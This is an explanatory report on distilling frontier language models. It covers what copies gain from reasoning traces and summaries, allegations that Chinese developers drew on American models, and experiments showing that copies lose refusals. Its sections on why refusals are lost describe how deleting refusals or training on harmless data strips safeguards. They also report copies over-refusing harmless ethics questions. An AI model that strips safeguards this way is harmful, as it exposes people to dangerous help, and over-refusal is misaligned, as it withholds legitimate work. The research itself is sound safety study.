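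The 2024 AIME scores are imprecise and may overstate the models' ability. Each year has only 30 problems, so 14 points is about four problems. Some models' training data may also have included the 2024 problems. Skywork's 7B and 32B models scored 52.3% and 69.0% on the 2025 competition, which took place after R1's release. Both scores are well below the models' 2024 results, though the 2025 problems may have been harder.

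Still, the order of training seems to matter a good deal. A model that almost never succeeds at a task gains little from reinforcement learning. After imitation, some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can build on those. This may be why the 32B model did so much better when it was trained on R1's traces first than with reinforcement learning alone. A test run immediately after imitation can therefore understate how capable the copy will be after reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of existing tests in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They found that data anyone could easily get from current APIs improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did.

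### Full traces against summaries

OpenAI's November comparison of a copy trained on full traces with one trained on summaries gave less clear-cut results on the same point. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on full traces scored higher when both copies could reason at length. 日本時事新聞 also gives the scores from before that step, which somewhat change the comparison. The scores below are percentages at the largest reasoning allowance.

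| Test | Stage of training | Copy trained on summaries | Copy trained on full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Imitation only | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Imitation only | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

On both tests, the copy trained on summaries and then given some reinforcement learning beat the copy trained on full traces without reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the summary copy could do almost nothing after imitation, but it reached 30.6% after a reinforcement-learning stage that OpenAI describes as light. This suggests that a copier who has only summaries but can run reinforcement learning will do better than one who steals full traces and only imitates them.

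A copier who can do both is better off still, which is OpenAI's reason for hiding the traces. Javaheri and colleagues found no such advantage for full traces after reinforcement learning. The two findings may not conflict, since the teachers, tasks and amounts of training were different. Longer reinforcement learning might have closed the gap OpenAI found. It had begun to narrow the gap on SEC-bench Pro, but the gap grew on ExploitBench.

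The advantage also depends on how long the copies are allowed to reason. The summary copy did better on ExploitBench when both had only a small reasoning allowance. One plausible explanation is that full traces teach a copy to reason at length, and a small allowance cuts it off before it finishes. Someone with little money for computing might therefore get more from the summary copy, though an attacker who badly wants one working exploit would presumably pay for the longer run.

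Published accounts of the experiment omit the starting model's name, its scores and the number of traces each copy saw, which limits what outsiders can conclude. Suppose the starting model would have scored 5% on ExploitBench after the same reinforcement learning without the teacher's help. About 21 points of the summary copy's 26.2% would then have come from the teacher, and hiding the traces would have prevented only a small part of the transfer. If the starting model would have reached 25% without that help, the copy learned almost nothing from the summaries, and hiding the traces worked very well. OpenAI's figures fit both cases. They also come from only one starting model, though OpenAI says it will test others and vary the training.

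Other results suggest that copies do learn something from summaries. In Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4.8, copies trained on summarised traces came within nine points of those trained on full ones at repairing software. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that copies trained on the summaries that commercial frontier models provide recovered "nontrivial capability" in mathematics. These copies learned from every sample equally. The researchers point out that a real copier would concentrate on the samples that help most, and when they let copies do this with outputs altered to resist copying, accuracy rose by roughly half. Most experiments that treat all samples equally will therefore underestimate how much ability a copy can take.

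### What Chinese models owe to American ones

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copy's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Of these, American companies can see only the number of outputs, which has grown enormously. The largest dataset in the Berkeley experiments held 150 million tokens. Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is at least a thousand times larger, and the traffic that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba may reach the scale of pretraining. The Berkeley team had doubted that anyone could gather so much data.

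About 800,000 samples from R1 were enough for DeepSeek to turn the Qwen models into strong reasoners. According to Interconnects, Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. DeepSeek's total was less than a fifth of the R1 set, which supports Lambert's judgement that its exchanges hardly mattered. Moonshot's was about four times the R1 set and MiniMax's about sixteen times, so those two companies had enough material for a large effect, if they could use it as well as DeepSeek used R1's.

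That condition may not hold, because an exchange with Claude in the middle of a long software task may be a single step, such as opening a file, while a sample from R1 was usually a whole solved problem with its working. Lambert adds that much of what people call distillation is running existing data through a model to clean and improve it, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. When a copier has the teacher grade answers, the teacher's text may never enter the training data. The same number of exchanges could therefore make a small contribution or a very large one.

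Only the developer has the data and records needed to retrain the model without the American outputs and compare the two versions, and doing so at full scale would be expensive. Publishing the weights doesn't help outsiders much, because they can't tell from the weights which skill came from which data. Even if a Chinese model writes very much like Claude, that is little evidence that it learned Claude's skills, because the 2023 copies wrote very much like ChatGPT and had learned hardly any of its skills.

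Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own service, and a developer may be using several American models, or text from them that other people have posted online. Lambert also says that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look closer to the American ones than they are. If so, the published scores overstate how much ability needs to be explained by copying.

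R1 is a disputed case. According to Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits large-scale reinforcement learning with significant gains. Both claims could be true, since reinforcement learning can build on a modest number of good traces. Nobody outside the two companies can say how capable R1 would have been without any such traces.

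Judgements of how much distillation contributes differ widely. The American security agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Lambert denies that it is a crucial factor in what their models gain after pretraining. He also doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months by which the companies trail. The experiments support a position between the two and suggest that the effect varies by company and skill. The R1 copy's 26-point advantage shows how much a developer can gain from a teacher model when its own reinforcement learning is weak or its model is small. A company that already does such training well at large scale should gain less in mathematics, where it can check its own model's answers. It might gain more in newer skills, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools, for which it has not yet built good exercises. Moonshot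 and MiniMax mostly asked Claude about those skills. This evidence does not support calling distillation the "core" of the strategy, but the known traffic is now about ten times what it was when Lambert formed his view, so it would be reasonable to move somewhat from his position towards the agencies'.

### What a copy still lacks

If neither the starting model nor the collected outputs contain a fact, the copy will not have it, and even skilled reasoning may not reconstruct it. This matters more for biology than for programming. A model that programs well can learn much of what it needs by reading unfamiliar code and running tests, but a biology question may depend on an experimental result that the model hasn't read about. There is also much less evidence of transfer in biology, where Anthropic gave no scores to support its claim.

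Copies are also less reliable than their best results suggest. DeepSeek had each copy answer the AIME problems 64 times and took the most common answer. By that measure the 7B copy scored 83.3%, the same as the 32B copy, although it was 17 points behind on single attempts. The small copy's most common answer was usually correct, but its individual attempts were often wrong. A user can take a vote when the answer is a number, but this is much harder for a long software task, in which one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

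There is less evidence about how copies perform on tasks the copier didn't sample. The 2023 copies got worse at factual questions after training on general conversation. OpenAI's copies learned from defensive security work and did fairly well on a test of attack skills, but attack and defence share most of their methods. A copy's new skills probably carry over better to tasks that resemble the sampled ones, but a copier can't tell how far they extend without testing. Gudibande and colleagues add that a copy takes on the teacher's weaknesses and biases as well as its strengths.

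They also thought that the teacher's ability roughly limits the copy's. That is true of pure imitation, but the Skywork models show that a copy can keep improving with reinforcement learning. The teacher can help set the tasks and mark the answers, and Wildeford and Bearman report OpenAI's claim that Chinese actors had tried to recreate the whole training pipeline through distillation. But whoever trains the copy still has to get chips and engineers from elsewhere.

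A company that distils its own model has more ways to improve the copy than an outsider does. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got its reasoning skills from a much larger Qwen model without reinforcement learning, partly through on-policy distillation. In this method, the copy generates its own attempts and the teacher evaluates each token, normally by supplying the probabilities that outsiders don't get. This corrects the copy's own mistakes, whereas an outsider's copy is trained mostly on text the teacher generated.

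An outside copier without good training methods of its own will therefore have to return to the teacher whenever it wants a better model, and will fall behind if it loses access. The accused Chinese companies probably do have good methods. Lambert thinks their published research clearly shows that they have excellent reinforcement learning systems, despite their shortage of chips.

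## Why refusals can be lost in copying

Someone who copies a model usually trains the copy for ability, but that training also changes how often the copy refuses requests.

### The training objective

A copier who has only the teacher's text fine-tunes the starting model to make that text as probable as possible. Let D be the collected data, a set of pairs that each consist of a prompt x and the teacher's answer y. Let θ stand for the copy's weights, and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with those weights gives exactly the answer y to the prompt x. The copier looks for the weights θ* that make the following sum as small as possible:

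θ* = arg min_θ Σ_{(x, y) ∈ D} −log p_θ(y | x)

Each term is zero if the copy is certain to give the teacher's answer, and grows as that answer becomes less probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds its own amount to the sum. A token adds about 0.1 if the copy gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

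*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) set out this method for machine translation. A large model translates every training sentence, and a small model then trains on those translations as if they were correct. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, used the same objective to copy a medical model, Meditron-7B, and pointed out that the objective includes nothing to preserve safety. It includes nothing specific to ability either. Training makes the copy more likely to give whatever answer the original model gave, whether that was a refusal or a correct diagnosis.

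The training loss includes only the prompts that the copier used. If those were all about programming, a copy that refuses every question about poisons and a copy that answers them all can fit the data equally well. Which one the copier gets depends on how the starting model treated such questions and on how training generalises. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training it on programming may also change how it responds to questions about poisons. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on a single task, such as writing poems or solving school mathematics problems, also began to follow other kinds of instructions.

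### Four routes of loss

A copy may lack the original model's refusals because the copier never asked that model anything harmful. Jahan and Sun sent the model they were copying 48,000 questions from public medical datasets, which gave it little reason to refuse. A copy trained on such answers has only its starting model's refusals, which may be few.

The copier may also have collected refusals and then removed them, since they don't improve abilities such as mathematics and their stock phrases make them easy to find. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divided typical refusals into a formulaic statement and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Models trained on the explanations alone still turned down nearly all plainly harmful requests. A copier who deletes only answers containing the stock phrases might therefore leave some restraint in the data by accident. Deleting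 every refusal, however, leaves only the harmful prompts that the teacher answered, so all the remaining examples of harmful requests teach the copy to comply.

Training on ordinary helpful answers can weaken refusals that the starting model already had. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early test of this, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on two widely used sets of everyday instructions, and their safety declined. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it declined more for some kinds of harm than for others.

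Finally, system-level safeguards such as filters and monitoring stay with the teacher's owner. A developer who relies less on trained refusals and more on filters outside the model may therefore make the original service safer while leaving less refusal behavior for a copy to learn.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

A model might lose its refusals because it forgets which requests are harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models. For each original model, they built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to sort requests into harmful and harmless. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions.

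In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. On requests from unfamiliar sources, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at that point, but only 38% at the last position before the answer begins.

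The model computes the first token of its answer at that position, so every training example affects what happens there. Training on thousands of helpful openings may teach the model to begin helpfully whatever the request. Cao and colleagues did not establish that the change at this position causes the weaker refusals, but the change does rule out the simplest version of the forgetting explanation.

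Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the fine-tuned model still represents the harm but no longer uses that information to refuse. They copied the final layer's internal state from a model that refused into its fine-tuned version. This restored 97% of the margin by which refusal words had outscored compliant ones. The final layer's state almost directly determines the next token, so the result is weaker evidence for their argument than the 97% figure suggests.

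Their repair experiments are better evidence. Making fine-tuned models begin their answers with an apology cut the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another, although an apology contains no information about what is harmful. Ten examples of safe responses were enough to undo the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A copier who notices that the refusals are gone can therefore restore many of them with little effort.

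The damage depends on both the content and the format of the training data. Cao and colleagues found that general instructions usually weakened refusals and coding instructions did so in 15 of 21 cases, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly didn't. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that distillation on harmless data generally did more damage when the training text included the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's.

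### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A copier has 100,000 prompts, of which 500 are harmful. The teacher refuses 490 of those and answers the other 10. The copier can train on all the prompts and responses, delete the 490 refusals, or leave out all 500 harmful prompts. In each case, the starting model refuses 80% of harmful requests before this training.

Suppose the copier trains on everything, and the copy can't tell the 10 harmful prompts that the teacher answered from the 490 that it refused. If the copy refuses such prompts with probability q, the choice between refusing and answering contributes this much to the sum:

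−490 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

The expression is smallest when q = 490/500, so a copy that fits the data perfectly refuses 98% of the time, more often than its starting model did.

The 98% is close to a best case, because 490 refusals make up only 0.49% of the data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made a model much safer with a few hundred safety examples, but those were 3% of the training set. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a share of about 5% is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. It isn't clear whether the number of refusals or their share of the data matters more.

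The quality of the safety examples also matters. *DataRx* (2026) found that a few good safety examples sharply reduced harmful answers, while adding more from a noisier collection made a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found copies that became less safe after training on a teacher's responses to harmful prompts. They suspect one cause was that roughly a third of the responses handled sensitive subjects carefully instead of simply refusing.

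If the copier deletes the refusals, 99,510 examples remain, including the 10 harmful prompts that the teacher answered. The same calculation then gives q = 0, because every harmful prompt left in the data has an answer. Ten examples may be too few for the copy to fully learn to answer harmful prompts, in which case it will behave more like a copy trained with no harmful prompts.

For a copy trained with no harmful prompts, the objective gives no answer, so the estimate needs an assumption about how far the habit of answering spreads. A simple one is

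r = r₀ × (1 − s)

where r₀ is the starting model's refusal rate, r is the copy's, and s is the share of previously refused requests that the copy now answers. If s is 0, the copy still refuses 80% of harmful requests. If s is 0.5, it refuses 40%, and if s is 1, it refuses none.

| What the copier trains on | Examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Copy's estimated refusal rate |
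|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 490 | 10 | 98% |
| Everything except the refusals | 99,510 | 0 | 10 | Between 0% and 80% × (1 − s) |
| Harmless prompts only | 99,500 | 0 | 0 | 80% × (1 − s) |

The value of s varies widely in real experiments. Jahan and Sun's starting model refused 11 of 50 harmful medical requests and their copy refused 3, so s was about 0.73. At that value, the copy in the example would refuse about 22% of harmful requests. s can also be estimated from Cao and colleagues' results if every response other than compliance counts as a refusal. It was close to 0 for most of their mathematics and medical fine-tunes, and between 0.34 and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B trained lightly on instructions. For one version of Ministral-8B it reached 0.89, and at that value the example's copy would refuse only 9% of harmful requests.

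Medical data had a large effect in one study and almost none in the other. Jahan and Sun trained on 25,000 examples, while Cao and colleagues used 1,600, and the two studies started from different models. The formula also assumes that refusals weaken equally for all kinds of harm, which the GPT-3.5 Turbo results contradict. The formula is useful mainly for showing how much depends on s, which a copier can't know without testing the copy.

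### Why ability should spread when refusal does not

The argument that copying is dangerous holds only if abilities carry over to subjects the copier hardly asked about and refusals do not. Yet both come from the same weights and the same training objective.

Copying may transfer abilities better than refusals because more of the examples train them. Nearly every answer exercises general reasoning, which Anthropic argues helps with almost any task. In the worked example, fewer than one in 200 examples train the copy to refuse.

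But models can learn to refuse very well from a few examples. Kim and Kim took models with no earlier instruction training and trained them on 256 refusals and 1,024 ordinary answers. The models then refused nearly all the harmful requests in two test sets. When the training refusals opened with a stock apology, the study's two main models also refused about half or more of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. By contrast, the 2023 copies of ChatGPT gained its style but little of its knowledge, despite training on far more data. Refusals may well be easier to copy than abilities when the data contain good examples of both.

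Refusals are probably lost because the copier selects for ability. The copier chooses prompts that teach useful skills, discards refusals, and keeps whichever version of the copy scores best. Those scores measure ability, so they don't reveal a loss of refusals unless the copier tests for it. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. It trained models on a teacher model's explanations to judge whether a question requires recognising real differences between groups of people. The models' judgements became more accurate, but their explanations became more harmful, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

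Selection explains why the abilities a copier wants survive better than refusals, but not why a copy should gain abilities the copier never sought. For example, someone copying programming skill doesn't select for knowledge of pathogens or for refusals to discuss them, so selection gives no reason to expect the copy to get better at biology.

Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. For refusals, a single direction of change accounted for 49% of the sensitivity, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. This suggests that refusals depend on fewer directions, which may make them easier to disrupt.

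Their tests only partly support this, however. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised one Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 86%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66% to 52%. After 5,000 examples the score was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a gentler method, which trains a small set of added weights, the score was 68% after 100 examples, while the rate of harmful answers rose to 25%. Refusals were more fragile than knowledge in these tests, but much of the damage to both came from the training method. The researchers studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

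Part of the asymmetry may come from counting the same change in two ways. If a copy learns to answer more kinds of question, this looks like a new ability when the questions are harmless and a lost safeguard when they are harmful. But the copy's answers aren't necessarily correct. If it stops refusing questions about nerve agents, it may reveal what its starting model already knew, or it may invent something plausible. A rise in harmful answers is therefore not enough to show that the copy gained any dangerous ability from the teacher.

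## What experiments show about the safety of copied models

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that safeguards "do not transfer" to copies. But in one of the earliest experiments on the question, in 2023, copies of ChatGPT picked up some of its restraint and almost none of its knowledge. Later experiments mostly found a loss of safeguards, sometimes a severe one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the copies trained on and in how often their starting models refused requests before the copying.

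### Copies that became less toxic

Gudibande and colleagues tested their ChatGPT copies with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into insults or abuse. Each model continued the openings, and an automatic scorer rated the text for toxicity. The copies were significantly less toxic than their starting models, and training on more of ChatGPT's answers reduced toxicity further, because the copies learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. The team counted this among the few real benefits of imitation. A developer with a strong base model could benefit from another company's safety training without paying people to write examples.

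The likely reason is that the training data contained refusals. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn down questionable requests, and the team removed only duplicates and text in other languages from the user conversations that made up most of its data. This is an inference, because the team didn't count the refusals. But the starting models were plain text predictors, and it is hard to see where else they would have learned to refuse.

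The result is narrow. Declining to continue an insult is easier than recognising a dangerous question about chemistry, and the team reported no scores for such questions. Its data also covered whatever people asked ChatGPT, while a company copying a model may collect almost only programming answers.

### A medical model copied from harmless answers

In December 2025, Jahan and Sun published the experiment that best supports Anthropic's claim. They trained Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of Meditron-7B's answers to ordinary medical questions, which took 16 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts, in ten categories from drug misuse to bioterrorism, to Meditron-7B, the copy and the original LLaMA-3 8B. A classifier called LLaMA Guard labeled the answers safe or unsafe. For a broader test, they used another language model to generate 5,000 more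 harmful prompts.

| | Starting model | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to refuse (50 prompts) | 78% | 14% | 94% |
| Unsafe answers (50 prompts) | 46% | 66% | 86% |
| Unsafe answers (5,000 generated prompts) | 48% | 49% | 65% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that "skills transfer, but safety does not". The evidence that safety got worse is fairly good. The test had only 50 prompts, but the paper also reports how often the models' verdicts agreed. Those counts imply that 21 prompts went from a safe answer to an unsafe one and only one went the other way, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The 5,000 generated prompts show a smaller change in the same direction.

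Lost refusals explain only part of the increase in unsafe answers. The starting model refused 11 of the 50 prompts, so at least 10 of the 21 newly unsafe answers were to prompts it had previously answered in a way the classifier rated safe. A model that isn't good at answering medical questions may give vague or irrelevant replies that do no harm. Training on 25,000 examples of direct medical answers probably made this model more direct with harmful questions too.

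The teacher, Meditron, is also a poor stand-in for a well-protected commercial model. It refused 43 of the 50 prompts, yet the classifier called 33 of its 50 answers unsafe, so at least 26 answers were counted as both refusals and unsafe. Meditron may often have given a warning followed by the harmful details, or one of the two measures may be unreliable. On the generated prompts, it was no safer than the starting model. All 33 prompts that drew an unsafe answer from Meditron also drew one from the copy, so the copy may have inherited some of its behaviour from Meditron. The teacher had so little safety to pass on that the experiment can't show what would happen to a copy of a well-protected model.

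The evidence that the copy learned medical skills from its teacher, Meditron, is weak, though it may have learned some. The paper gives no scores on medical exams, only measures of how closely the models' answers resemble each other. On BERTScore, which compares meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1, the copy's answers scored 0.42 against the teacher's, while the untrained starting model's scored 0.50. On another measure, the copy scored slightly higher than the starting model, 0.35 to 0.32. The paper's discussion section lists the copy's similarity to the teacher as 0.54, but in the results that figure is the copy's similarity to its own starting model.

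Smaller training sets also reduced safety. A version trained on about 1,000 answers from a single dataset gave unsafe responses to 68% of the 50 prompts. The rate was 76% with 5,000 answers and 86% with 10,000, the same as for the full copy. The study did not test a LLaMA-3 trained on an equal number of medical answers not written by a teacher model, so it doesn't show whether the harm came from copying Meditron or would have followed from training on any large set of medical answers.

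### Harmless training with and without a teacher

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals even when the goal isn't to copy another model, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Whether copying another model weakens refusals further is an open question.

Budathoki and colleagues published an experiment in September 2026 that helps answer this question. They used three pairs of open-weight chat models, each pair from one family. Each pair had a teacher with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a smaller model with 2 to 3 billion that already refused most harmful requests. They trained the smaller models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. For the distilled versions, half of the training objective was to match the dataset's reference answers and half was to match the teacher's probabilities. Other versions learned from the reference answers alone.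 They also trained with and without the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

| Model and test | Before training | Reference answers only, with markers | Distilled, without markers | Distilled, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
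| LLaMA 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

With the markers, having a teacher changed the result by about two points or less in four of the six rows. It clearly worsened the other two, the HarmBench results for LLaMA and Gemma. Much of the harm that people attribute to distillation therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on harmless answers, whoever wrote them. The damage also varies widely between models. After the same training, Gemma's failures on SORRY-Bench more than tripled, while Qwen's rose by a few points.

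Leaving out the markers preserved most of the refusals, except in LLaMA's HarmBench result, but the copies learned less. LLaMA's score for how closely its answers to new instructions matched reference answers rose from about 20 to 25 without the markers and to 29 with them. A copier who wants a good chatbot will probably use the markers.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format used to train the copy, but one of their follow-up tests fits this explanation badly. When the LLaMA copy used the markers but its teacher didn't, 13.4% of the HarmBench requests succeeded, fewer than the 29.8% when neither used them. The worst results came when both used markers, and it isn't clear why the combination should matter so much. The experiment also gave the copies the teacher's full probabilities, which an outsider rarely gets, and didn't cover programming or mathematics, the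 subjects commercial copiers care about most.

A copy can also become more harmful than both its starting model and its teacher. In *DART*, published in April 2026, Pan and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat as the teacher and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model. The copy's accuracy at judging when a question requires treating groups of people differently rose from 39% to 68%. But 27% of the explanations it gave with its judgements (435 of 1,624) were more harmful than the starting model's for the same questions. Only 2% of the teacher's explanations had faults of this kind. Training had worsened an existing fault in 275 of the 435 cases and introduced a new one in the other 160. The copy seems to have learned from the teacher to be decisive about sensitive subjects without learning the teacher's care.

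Most of these faults were failures to point out a prejudiced assumption, not abuse, and none fell into the study's most extreme category. Asking the teacher for more cautious explanations reduced the number of cases from 435 to 182, but it also lowered accuracy on questions where everyone should be treated alike from 72% to 60%. Repairing the copy afterwards worked better, leaving 119 cases with no loss of accuracy. The figure of 119 is probably too low, because the researchers took faulty explanations from their test questions, trained the copy on corrected versions, and then scored it on the same questions.

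They also ran the repaired copy on 5,920 prompts from four other safety tests. The starting model had declined to answer 23% of them. The copy declined none, but its language was less toxic than the starting model's on two of the tests and no more toxic on the other two. A model can therefore refuse less without writing more toxic text, so a study that measures only one of these changes can mislead readers about the other.

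### Copies of reasoning models

Copies that learn from reasoning traces raise the same problem. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models. Developers had made the reasoning models by distillation from a stronger reasoning model, by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, or by reinforcement learning. On a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the ordinary models resisted 80% and the distilled models resisted 20%. Results on other tests were more mixed.

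| Test, with neutral instructions | Ordinary chat models | Distilled | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% | 82.7% | 15.8% |

The distilled models were hardly more toxic than the ordinary ones, and they protected personal data better. After seeing examples of how to refuse, they gave away someone's details in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the ordinary models. These copies could still refuse, but they often refused harmless questions. They turned down about a third of the ethics questions, which asked only whether some everyday act was wrong.

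Reasoning traces usually come from another model, so what Kini and colleagues call fine-tuning on traces is close to distillation, yet its results were far worse than distillation's on toxicity and privacy. That difference alone is reason to be wary of general claims about how distillation affects safety. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also imperfect, because one of the models in that group, DeepScaleR, is an R1 copy with further training. The study also compares DeepSeek's smallest R1 copy with Alibaba's general chat model of the same size, rather than with the mathematics model the copy was built from, so some of the difference between the two may predate distillation.

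A team at the telecoms company China Unicom got much milder results with copies of R1 (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). The team put risky questions in Chinese to all six of DeepSeek's R1 copies and to the chat models it took to be their starting models.

| Copy of R1 | Harmful answers: chat model | Harmful answers: copy | Refusals: chat model | Refusals: copy |
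|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.8% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.1% | 3.0% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 8B | 3.7% | 3.0% | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 63.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Llama 70B | 6.9% | 3.5% | 52.5% | 55.1% |

Refusals changed little. In every pair where the chat model had given harmful answers, the copy gave them less often, and the average rate fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The other two chat models had given no harmful answers, but their copies gave a few. Zhang and colleagues still describe distillation as harmful overall, because other measures got worse. The share of questions that received a responsible answer fell from 56% to 51%. All six copies were worse at recognising discriminatory content, the 7B copy by 25 percentage points.

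The Chinese benchmark may partly explain why these results differ from the drop from 80% to 20% in the other study. It covers discrimination, violations of social values, commercial misconduct and infringement of rights, and some of its categories, such as inciting separatism, reflect Chinese content rules. R1 comes from a Chinese company and may have learned restraint on such topics, which its copies could have learned from it. The benchmark's questions were also mostly straightforward, while the other study's prompts were designed to get around refusals. A good score on the Chinese benchmark is weak evidence of whether a copy would help with a cyberattack.

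The 32B copy actually started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which Alibaba hadn't yet turned into a chat model. If that base model seldom refused anything, as is usual before such training, then most of the copy's refusals must have come from R1's outputs. The copy would then be a second case, after the ChatGPT copies, of a model learning restraint by imitation. Its refusal rate was within a point of the rate Alibaba achieved with its own safety training. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the base model, so this explanation remains a guess.

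### Building safety into a copy

Some researchers have deliberately tried to transfer safety from one model to another. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a written safety policy along with each request, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A filter discards the unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains a weaker model on the reasoning and answers, so that the weaker model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. A copier could use the same method with any model whose reasoning it can collect.

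In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models on the safety reasoning of seven teachers, several of them copies of R1. The larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't reliably produce safer students. Students of small teachers lost much of their general ability. Qwen2.5-14B's score on tests of general ability fell by 48% to 57% after it learned from a 1.5B teacher's reasoning. Training a capable model on a much weaker model's reasoning evidently makes it reason worse, even when the subject is safety.

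The students also kept some unsafe habits from their starting models. When Pathmanathan and Huang asked a student the same harmful question eight times, it answered safely more than half the time on a large share of the questions it had failed on the first try. Its unsafe answers tended to be those where its internal state was closest to the starting model's. When the researchers selected the answer furthest from the starting model by this measure, harmful answers fell by 28% to 35% on three tests. The procedure requires generating eight times as much text, and it lowered the students' scores by 8% in school mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

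Whether a teacher's safety examples help depends heavily on the examples. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared several ways of training small Qwen3 reasoning models. Two methods used SafeChain and STAR-1, which are sets of safety examples that larger teacher models wrote. STAR-1 keeps only the best 1,000, with reasoning based on written policies. DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse without reasoning. ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, uses no outside teacher. The model receives each harmful request with a note saying that the request is harmful and should be refused. It writes its own reasoning and refusal, then later trains on what it wrote, without the note. The safety score below averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusals on harmless questions, so lower is better. The reasoning score averages four tests of mathematics and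 science, where higher is better.

| Training | Safety, 0.6B | Reasoning, 0.6B | Safety, 1.7B | Reasoning, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | 35.3 | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 43.9 | 40.6 | 35.4 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain (teacher's examples) | 45.3 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 (teacher's examples) | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe (own examples) | 29.7 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 64.4 |

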